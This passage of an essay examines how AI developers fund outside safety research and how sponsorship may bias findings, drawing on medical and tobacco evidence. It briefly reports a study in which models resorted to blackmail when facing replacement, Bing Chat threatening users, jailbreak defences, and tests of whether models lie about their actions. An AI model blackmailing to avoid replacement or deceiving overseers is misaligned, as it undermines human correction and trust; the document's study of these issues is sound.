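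The lawsuit produced evidence for both sides. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his notes that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster" at that point. Two months later he told Musk that the rich people he had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. But Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring", with very little cash in reserve, after Musk suspended his payments. Brockman's notes were private, whereas Altman was defending himself against Musk and so had a reason to emphasise the damage. But Brockman could not have known how far the next year's fundraising would fall short.

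The effect of the $30 million grant depends heavily on how much other money OpenAI could use, as a simple model shows. Suppose that OpenAI could run experiments costing $1 million each, and that each had an independent 1 percent chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. Without the grant, donations of $103 million would pay for 103 experiments and give a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰³). With the grant, 133 experiments would raise the chance to 74 percent. If OpenAI could have drawn on the whole $1 billion, success would have been almost certain with or without the grant. The grant would also have made no difference if another donor or investor would have provided the $30 million instead.

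Given Musk's withdrawal, it is unlikely that the full billion was available. Given Brockman's account, investors would quite likely have filled a gap of $30 million, perhaps on terms that gave them more influence. I think the money probably had only a small effect on the pace of AI, but the evidence does not establish even whether it sped AI up or slowed it down.

The benefits are equally hard to establish. Supporters of the grant say that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance. According to a second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy employee believed that the grant had led to real improvements but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't check the claim. Some people also credited the grant for OpenAI's July 2023 promise to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far for alignment research over the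 next four years. Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that research less than a year after announcing it.

Karnofsky has defended the decision. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, but thought that OpenAI had also set useful precedents and took the risks more seriously than a company that might have existed in its place. He considered it highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He also treated that question as separate from whether the grant was justified, since much of the grant's purpose was to gain a part in the company's early decisions.

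Karnofsky made a more general case in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said that a careful company at the front of the field could pay for safety research, develop tests for dangerous abilities and influence regulation. But he said it could also do great harm if it put profit and speed first, and it would have to pursue some commercial success to have any influence. He reminded listeners that his wife was Anthropic's president, and 80,000 Hours disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.

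People who agree about the facts can still disagree about how to weigh a small acceleration against a small improvement in safety. In one online argument, a defender of the grant thought that making OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment would easily justify speeding up the race by 0.001 percent. A critic suspected, but wasn't sure, that a 0.1 percent speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good. If transformative AI were otherwise 20 years away, 0.001 percent would be less than two hours and 0.1 percent would be about a week. A week's acceleration seems worth accepting for a lasting 5 percent improvement at a leading developer, but nobody has shown that the improvement happened or lasted, and the grant's effect on recruitment could have sped up development by much more than a week.

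Open Philanthropy was better placed than anyone to assess its influence on OpenAI. The review it planned for the end of the three-year grant would have come before the Amodeis left and while Karnofsky was still on the board. If it carried out that review, publishing even a redacted version would show what Karnofsky asked OpenAI to do and whether OpenAI did it.

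## What AI developers give to outside safety research

OpenAI, which received money from a safety donor in 2017, was itself funding safety researchers by the end of 2023. AI developers now also offer outsiders fellowships and free use of their models, and make large gifts to advocacy groups. Developers' control over the research varies widely. A developer may choose both the researchers and the question, or it may only add to a budget that a government panel allocates.

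### Direct grants

OpenAI launched its Fast Grants in December 2023 as part of its Superalignment project, which sought ways to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI ran the $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. One reader of the announcement said that at least half the money was Schmidt's.

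OpenAI's funding priorities included weak-to-strong generalisation (how a capable model behaves when a less capable supervisor trains it), interpretability, and scalable oversight (using AI to help people judge work too complex for them to check alone). Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

Fewer than 2 percent of applicants won an OpenAI grant, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024). If OpenAI made 50 grants, there were more than 2,500 applicants. Oxford's grant pays for a doctoral student's interpretability research. The student's own plan formed the core of the proposal, so OpenAI's list of topics left room for researchers' ideas.

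By the time Oxford announced the award in November 2024, OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team. The student still had the grant, but the programme seems to have had only one round. OpenAI got outside work on problems it was already studying, as well as contact with people it might later hire.

### Pooled funds

The developers that contributed to the AI Safety Fund set it up in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the fund with advice from a committee that OpenAI said would include independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies.

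The fund invited its first grantees instead of holding an open competition. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it paid only for research on models already in use and promised to make the results public. Funding only this research suited people who test existing models, but it excluded theorists and anyone trying to build AI on different principles. Later calls were open and covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The 11 winners of those calls received more than $5 million in total, an average of about $450,000 each.

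In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum, an association of AI developers, now manages money meant for independent research on its members' products. It reserves the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

Developers get useful tests from the fund. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote 322 questions, many with original photographs, to measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can use them. A shared test costs each company less than writing its own and lets outsiders compare models.

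The Forum is also paying for a laboratory experiment with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices attempt a biological procedure with either an AI model or only the internet. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that independent experts in biosafety and national security will review the results and decide when to release them. This keeps the companies from suppressing an unfavorable result, but it also means the researchers can't choose when to publish.

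Britain's AI Security Institute has kept more distance between developers and grantees. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon's contribution included up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, another funder. OpenAI later gave about a fifth of the final £27 million.

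The UK AI Security Institute set the research priorities. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving their proposal with an assigned adviser, who did not sit on the final panel. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who are applying the theory of incentives to AI.

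OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that its money only allowed more of the approved projects to go ahead. The timing supports this, because OpenAI announced its gift four months after the deadline for full proposals. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and the final decisions drew on those scores. The institute does not appear to have said which funders did so.

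The institute normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and requires a final report. A grantee that spends £40,000 a month therefore needs at least that much in hand before the first payment, which is easier for a university than for a new organisation. The institute can pay in advance in exceptional cases.

Government involvement hasn't made the programme permanent. In February the UK AI Security Institute said applications for another round would open in the summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

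### Fellowships and free credits

Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has now taken more than 200. Fellows work full-time for four months on projects that they choose from Anthropic researchers' proposals and help to shape. They do not need a doctorate or published papers. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered each fellow $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $125,000 a person over 17 weeks, excluding the cost of mentors' time.

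Fellows mostly use publicly available models, and the programme aims for results that anyone can read. More than 65 percent have published work from their fellowship, according to Anthropic. One group put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Another released a tool for tracing some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

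Anthropic also benefits directly. A fellow developed a method that needs only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the company made it a key part of its safeguards. More than 35 percent of past fellows have joined Anthropic's safety staff. The programme no longer covers only safety. USC Viterbi (2026) lists separate tracks for January 2027 in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine-learning systems, both of which can help make models more capable.

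Free credits reach more people but are worth much less. Anthropic and OpenAI usually give each successful applicant up to $1,000 in credits to spend on released models, about as much as an Anthropic fellow can spend on computing in two days. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, prefers researchers with little money and accepts topics such as fairness and AI's effects on society. Its credits expire after a year.

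Anthropic limits its credits to safety topics that it considers high priority. It sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week, and it neither replies to unsuccessful applicants nor explains its decisions. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) also warns that recipients must obey the usual rules for using its models. Researchers studying jailbreaks have to try to make a model misbehave, and they may lose access for doing so. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can seek an exemption through that employee, which leaves those with good ideas but no such contact at a disadvantage. The company also runs a separate reward scheme for finding jailbreaks.

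Credits also favour research on models over research on people, since researchers can't use them to pay interviewers or volunteers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It found wide agreement that studies of human subjects were valuable, but the main obstacle to doing them was a shortage of time, money and participants. More free credits would do little to relieve that shortage.

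### Gifts to advocacy and public-interest groups

Anthropic's largest known gift of this kind went to an advocacy group, Public First Action, which received $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The $40 million total is more than the full budgets of the Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project combined. Public First Action campaigns for AI safeguards among the public and politicians in both major American parties. Anthropic (2026) calls for governments to make developers test dangerous models and submit to independent evaluation, and to have the power to block a model's release. It also calls for tighter export controls on advanced chips.

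Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence an election. Neither side mentioned this restriction in February, and many news outlets assumed that the money would help elect candidates. Transformer revealed the restriction in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, after asking whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. It suggested that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First Action, which looked like a serious rival to Leading the Future, a campaign group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

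A restricted gift can still indirectly help a group spend more on elections. Groups like Public First Action must usually keep political activity below half of their spending. Suppose such a group has only $10 million, all of it unrestricted. It could spend just under $5 million on elections. A $20 million gift for public education would raise its total budget to $30 million and the limit to just under $15 million, so it could spend the whole $10 million on elections. There is no evidence that Public First Action did this, and when Transformer reported the restriction, the group's only disclosed contribution to its allied election committees was $50,000. Anthropic's staff can also give their own money, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to an allied committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

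The Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that children use, takes money from companies whose products it tests. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, launched it in May 2026 with an annual budget of $20 million. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropists, but its public list of funders doesn't include individual amounts. Funders have no say in its research, and their current employees cannot sit on its board of advisers (Common Sense Media, 2026).

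Common Sense Media had already criticised its future funders, rating ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press. Those ratings clearly did not stop the gifts, but a better test of independence will be whether the institute's ratings stay as harsh once its budget depends partly on those companies. The nonprofit is also tied to OpenAI through a proposed California ballot measure on children's use of AI. In January 2026 the two merged their competing proposals and announced their joint support for the result.

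### The case for accepting

When researchers refuse a developer's money, the company keeps it and can spend it on making its models more capable, while the project it would have funded may never happen. Developers create much of the risk and hope to profit from the technology, so it seems fair for them to pay to study the dangers. If every careful researcher refused on principle, the grants would go to people who had thought less about the conflict of interest.

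Even a small share of developers' budgets would be a lot of money for outside researchers. At the low end of one rough estimate, developers spend $400 million a year on internal safety work. Giving outside researchers an additional 10 percent of that would provide $40 million, more than the Alignment Project's first round. This funding would also make nonprofits less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

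Developers can also offer access to their unreleased models, which no philanthropist can buy. OpenAI says that developers are best placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a great deal of computing, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. If that is right, outsiders can add most by pursuing ideas that don't fit a company's plans, and access to the models would let them test more of those ideas.

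Working with a developer can also change what the developer does. Outsiders can publish a good defence against jailbreaks and then wait years to see whether a company adopts it. The Anthropic fellow had mentors inside the company, and the defence the fellow worked on went into a product that many people use. For researchers who care mainly about preventing harm, this influence may be the best reason to accept a developer's support.

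### The case against

A developer can withdraw support when its priorities change, and lost access may be harder to replace than lost money. A group that loses a grant can look for another donor, but one that has spent two years building methods around one company's models can't get those models from anyone else. The company can also suspend the group's account for experiments that break the usage rules, so researchers may start to avoid such experiments without anyone asking them to.

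Safety grants also improve a developer's reputation at very little cost. OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project was about 0.0015 percent of the company's roughly $500 billion value. The company can now show politicians that independent researchers accept its support, while it still decides when each model is safe enough to release. Nobody has shown that such a grant persuaded a government to regulate less. But the good publicity could easily be worth more to the company than the research, especially when the recipient is well known for its independence.

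Fellowships can draw talent away from independent organisations. If 35 percent of 200 fellows join Anthropic, the company gains 70 employees, compared with about 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. These people would still work on safety, and Anthropic says it has helped many others find safety jobs elsewhere. But their employer would have a say in what the 70 study and publish.

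Studies of other industries suggest that sponsorship can affect a study's findings. Even if every result is honest, developers' money can influence which questions researchers study. The danger is that outside researchers end up working on problems that companies would have paid to solve anyway.

### Which topics developers neglect

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published from January 2022 to July 2024. They assigned each paper to a single topic and judged how much each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. The table shows the four topics with the most papers, followed by the three that they expected companies to keep neglecting.

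| Topic | Papers | A company's reasons to pay, or not to |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical recruits and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Lets companies sell AI for riskier uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators and customers |
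| Safety by design (building AI on principles that make it easier to prove safe) | 2 | Slow, speculative and unlikely to improve current products |
| Model organisms (simple models given a dangerous trait for study) | 1 | May alarm the public and increase legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Useful for products, but hard to blame any one company for failures |

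Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. OpenAI's Fast Grants had three main topics, all of which fall under these two headings. One was interpretability, and Delaney and colleagues count the other two, weak-to-strong generalisation and scalable oversight, as work on human feedback. The AI Safety Fund concentrated on evaluations, another topic companies need for their own purposes. Both programmes largely paid outsiders to do more of what developers were already doing.

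The counts are only a rough guide to what companies study. They leave out unpublished research, which may be common in robustness because a published defence can help attackers. They also miss some multi-agent work at DeepMind, partly because the search relied on words in papers' titles. The assessment of incentives is based on the researchers' own judgement.

Companies have since put money into all three neglected topics. Anthropic's fellows now study model organisms. The Alignment Project, whose backers include developers, is funding LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to work on an AI that is safe by design. In 2026 Google DeepMind joined several other funders in a $10 million programme on multi-agent safety, announced in Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, runs the call for proposals,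 and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers up to $1 million per project. In two of these three cases, developers gave through a pool shared with governments and philanthropists. Pooling may therefore broaden the choice of topics as well as protect the selection of projects, though three cases are too few to be sure.

How much a grant adds depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. Suppose a developer gives a university $1 million for interpretability and cuts its own planned work on the subject by $700,000. The field gains $300,000 of extra research, although the university may publish more of its work than the developer would have. If the developer gives the same sum to safety by design, where it had planned no work, nearly all of the money funds extra research.

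Donors shouldn't fund a topic just because companies ignore it. Delaney and colleagues warn that their counts do not show which topics are promising, and companies may have good reasons to avoid some of them. MIRI did more than anyone to promote the study of agent foundations, a branch of safety by design, but has moved away from that work because it doubted that results would come in time. Developers have plenty of reasons to pay for safety evaluations, but they also have a reason to prefer tests that their models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore argue that governments and philanthropists should fund evaluations however much the companies spend.

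## What sponsorship does to research findings

Developers' money can draw researchers towards some safety topics and away from others without changing any results, which is called an agenda effect. A sponsorship effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor. Medical researchers have measured sponsorship effects for decades, but researchers who study AI have mostly counted how many scientists have ties to companies, which is much easier.

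### How a sponsor can shape research

A company can get favourable findings from honest scientists by choosing which questions to fund. American cigarette companies set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent work on smoking and health. By 1986 it boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. But Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, note that most of the money went to research unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, including basic cancer science and studies of whether keeping pet birds caused lung disease. Food companies seem to have had similar preferences. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of the projects they sponsored, in which 40 percent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 percent at highly processed food.

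A sponsor can also influence findings through its choice of researchers, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial selection". For example, makers of drugs for irregular heartbeats funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective, and the funding helped those scientists become prominent.

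Suppose 100 researchers each run one study of whether a chatbot harms teenagers. Half run short experiments, which find harm 20 percent of the time. The other half follow users for years and find harm 60 percent of the time. Together they produce 40 studies that find harm and 60 that don't. If the chatbot's maker pays the first group to run three studies each instead of one, there will be 200 studies, of which 60 find harm. The share that find harm will fall from 40 to 30 percent, although nobody will have changed a method or hidden a result.

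Sponsors can influence the design of a study more directly. A company testing a new drug can compare it with a placebo or another of its own drugs instead of a competitor's best product. Researchers also decide how strong the evidence must be before they report an effect. In one study of the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta found a 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015. Because the team had tested many outcomes, it adjusted the p-value to 0.076 and treated the result as not statistically significant. Yet in a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers had accepted any p-value below 0.1. Adjusting for many tests is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to applying a stricter standard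 to possible harms than to benefits.

Researchers can also describe their results more favourably than the data justify, and sponsors can stop them from publishing. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* describes companies that offer scientists generous resources but restrict their right to publish. This gives the companies control of the results and keeps the scientists too busy to work on anything else.

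Companies can most easily block research by their own staff. Four Meta employees alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including by deleting evidence, and gave the US Congress documents to support the allegation. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Delays can do similar damage without bad intent. Academics in one data-sharing programme waited almost two years for Meta's data. Several papers had come out before anyone noticed that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences.

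Researchers may also censor themselves without any action by the sponsor. Those who get data from a platform may avoid publishing findings from data they collected without its permission, for fear of losing access. Abdalla and Abdalla mention the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its money from industry and has said little about ethical problems at the companies that fund it. They accept that the funding may not be the reason. The same doubt applies to most cases of suspected self-censorship, since many researchers have no wish to comment on companies.

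### What medical researchers have measured

Drug trials are well suited to measuring sponsorship effects. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to compare. The best summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which specialises in reviewing medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

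The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the share of one group with some outcome divided by the share of another group with the same outcome, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor (92.1 percent), compared with 85 of 106 trials with a mixture of industry and other funding (80.2 percent). The risk ratio is 92.1 ÷ 80.2, or about 1.15, so the trials funded only by industry were about 15 percent more likely to favour the sponsor.

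The same trials have an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes the effect look much larger. The odds are the number of trials that favoured the sponsor divided by the number that didn't. They were 279 to 24 (11.6) for the first group and 85 to 21 (4.0) for the second, and 11.6 ÷ 4.0 is 2.9. Odds ratios and risk ratios differ most when an outcome is common, as it was here. Anyone who read this odds ratio as a risk ratio would think that industry funding nearly tripled the chance of a favourable result.

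Cochrane's main results compare company-sponsored studies with all others:

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Results on the product's harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

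The confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies did. The interval for harms runs from well below 1 to nearly 3, so it is unclear from the review whether sponsored studies understate side effects. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence on whether products work as moderate and the evidence on studies' conclusions as low.

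Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored trials were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments and keeping track of them, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane therefore concluded that the standard checks on a trial's quality miss an industry bias. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the team listed possible causes that included how sponsors frame the question and "spin" in the conclusions. The lower agreement between results and conclusions is consistent with spin. Part of the gap could also be innocent, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work.

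The effect does not appear in every study. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found an association with positive results and six did not. Most of the 11 used fairly arbitrary samples.

Research on tobacco shows a much larger effect. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors judged each review's quality without knowing who wrote it or what Barnes and Bero's hypothesis was. Of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful, 29 had authors who had taken money from tobacco companies or taken part in activities they sponsored. Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic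 and year, and found that only an author's ties to the industry predicted this conclusion.

The odds ratio for calling passive smoking harmless, comparing authors with industry ties to those without, was 88.4, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. If an author without ties had a 10 percent chance of calling it harmless (odds of 1 to 9), a similar author with ties would have a chance of about 91 percent, which is nine times as likely, not 88 times. The study cannot show whether the money changed authors' minds or the companies had sought out people who already doubted the danger.

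Court cases later made public millions of pages of the tobacco companies' internal documents. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* says that only these documents revealed how the companies developed and presented results to support their lobbying. No comparable archive exists for AI developers.

Some other large ratios come from very small samples. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found that three of four reviews of artificially sweetened drinks sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without that sponsorship. The risk ratio is 17.25, with a confidence interval from 2.34 to 127.29. If one of the three favourable reviews had not been favourable, the ratio would have been 11.5.

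### Company ties in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for evidence of funding from large technology companies, a group in which they included OpenAI. They found enough information on 149 professors, of whom 77, or 52 percent, had ever received a grant or award from one of the companies. Among those who had written about the ethics of AI, the figure was 58 percent (19 of 33). When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the figure for the ethics group rose to 97 percent.

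Because the funding of 118 professors is unknown, the true share with company funding could be anywhere between 29 percent and 73 percent. AI researchers in general had company funding just as often as those who wrote about ethics (48 of 83, or 58 percent), so there is no sign in the data that companies singled out ethicists. A small award from 15 years ago also counts the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to have shown that the money changed anyone's findings, though they think it probably influences researchers whether or not the companies intend it to.

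In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15 and 20 percent of the papers with only academic authors included thanks to a company in their acknowledgements. Only three of all the papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. In 2020, NeurIPS, the largest of the conferences, began requiring authors to disclose their funding.

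Hagendorff and Meding also found that company papers used words such as "safety", "fairness" and "privacy" about as often as academic ones. That counts against the idea that companies ignore the social effects of AI, but a word search does not show whether a paper reports a serious problem or plays one down.

Natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, has especially close ties to companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers and found that 28 percent had at least one author from a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. The paper counts any such author as a conflict of interest, but says that a conflict is not necessarily a problem.

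Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, examined a random sample of 100 papers from one leading conference in 2022. They found that 44 had company authors and 87 used pretrained models, nearly all of which came from companies. A researcher with no company funding may therefore still depend on a company's product. Aitken and colleagues say this does not prove that companies control the field, and they cite evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can explore newer topics.

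Even simple counts of industry ties depend on how ties are defined. For 2022 papers in the field's main archive, Bosten and Kleinberg's method puts the share with company ties at 36 percent, while Aitken and colleagues use an earlier figure of 13.3 percent. For AI research more broadly, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) estimates that the share of industry-funded papers rose from less than 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020. It also finds that these papers increasingly cite one another.

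Many ties probably remain hidden. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. They found that 49 percent had an author whose ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft were recent enough to require disclosure, but fewer than half of those papers disclosed them. For academics who had served as editors, the team could also check public records against CVs. The records included only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If AI researchers' funding is as hard to trace, the counts of industry ties in their field are much too low.

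Non-disclosure has also affected the debate on AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that a prominent policy article had left out the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to major regulation. Its publishers later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name those affiliations. Casper and colleagues disagree with the article's argument, so they had a reason to look for faults. The omission doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers should have known about the affiliations.

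### Evidence on topics and findings

Two of the recent studies also look at what researchers work on. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers they studied into five subjects and found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users for misinformation, but the team could not show that industry money had caused it. Researchers may have needed companies' help more for one kind of study than for the other.

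In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to help sort 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, written at five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias in models that people were already using. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion or misinformation. The study compares companies' own employees with academics, some of whom may have had company funding.

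The evidence on industry ties is much better in medicine than in AI safety, but *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that scholars still disagree about whether these ties distort medical research agendas. Many studies rely on asking scientists, who may not notice the influence.

No published study appears to have measured a sponsorship effect in AI safety. The research on AI professors, conference papers and natural language processing measures industry ties, and Strauss and colleagues measure research topics. None tests whether developer-funded studies reach more favourable results than similar studies without that funding.

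### How far the medical evidence applies

Money probably influences AI researchers in some of the same ways it influences medical researchers. Hagendorff and Meding cite studies showing that small gifts influence even physicians who are sure they are unaffected, and there is no obvious reason why computer scientists would be immune. Technology companies also treat funding as a source of bias in their critics. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Google dismissed a watchdog's criticism because the watchdog was funded by Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google.

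AI safety lacks some of medicine's safeguards, but its results can be much easier to check. Public registers of clinical trials let outsiders notice when a company starts a trial and never publishes the result, while technology journals rarely require anything similar. Repeating a drug trial takes patients and often years, whereas anyone with enough computing power can repeat an experiment on an open-weight model if the researchers release what others need. In the sample that Aitken and colleagues examined, 94 percent of academic papers came with public code, compared with 75 percent of those with a company author. Outsiders cannot repeat an experiment on an unreleased model without the developer's help.

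The size of the effect in drug trials is much harder to apply to AI safety research. The sponsor of a drug trial wants the drug to work, so the favourable result is clear before the trial begins. An AI developer likewise wants its new defence against jailbreaks to work, but it may also benefit from alarming results. Evidence that advanced models are dangerous can make a company's technology look powerful, make a competitor's model look worse, or support rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. In many safety studies, it isn't clear which result would favour the sponsor.

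Developers also publish findings that embarrass them. In their study of blackmail by AI models, for instance, Anthropic's fellows reported the behaviour in Anthropic's own models as well as other developers'. A tobacco company in the 1960s is unlikely to have funded and publicised equivalent research on its own products. But the finding also helped Anthropic, which wants governments to require safety testing, and it embarrassed several developers rather than Anthropic alone.

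Outsiders also cannot tell how much a company leaves unpublished. A developer that publishes four unflattering results may have had five or 50. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant threatened some users. Casper and colleagues complain that the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

Tobacco is a poor guide to the size of any effect in AI safety. Cigarette companies were defending a product they privately knew to be deadly, and their lawyers often decided which research to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the comparison is imperfect, partly because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Drug trials are a better comparison for studies in which a developer clearly wants one answer, such as tests of whether its safeguards work. A modest bias like the one Cochrane found would not be surprising in those studies. For research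 on how models behave or why, the older evidence gives little idea of the size or even the direction of any bias.

Researchers could test directly whether sponsorship affects AI safety findings by collecting studies of whether particular safeguards work, recording who paid for each, and having people who don't know the funder judge how favourable the results are. If half of the independent studies were favourable and sponsorship raised that share by Cochrane's estimate of 27 percent, researchers would need about 210 independent studies and 210 sponsored ones for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Delaney and colleagues found only 80 technical safety papers of any kind from three leading developers over two and a half years. An experiment that assigned funders at random would give clearer answers, and economists have run a similar experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian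 state of Gujarat.

Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a cheaper method of comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. This controls for many of the differences between people who take company jobs and people who don't. Bosten and Kleinberg's collection of papers is already public, so someone could try this now for language research, although a change in a person's findings might still reflect better data or a new subject.

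## Payment, access and publication rights in outside testing

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests or reviews a developer's models or safety practices without being part of the company. It might give a model many questions or scenarios to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it lies about what it has done. The developer can then add safeguards, test again and decide whether to release the model. This work is more exposed to a sponsorship effect than most AI safety research, because the developer usually wants a particular answer.

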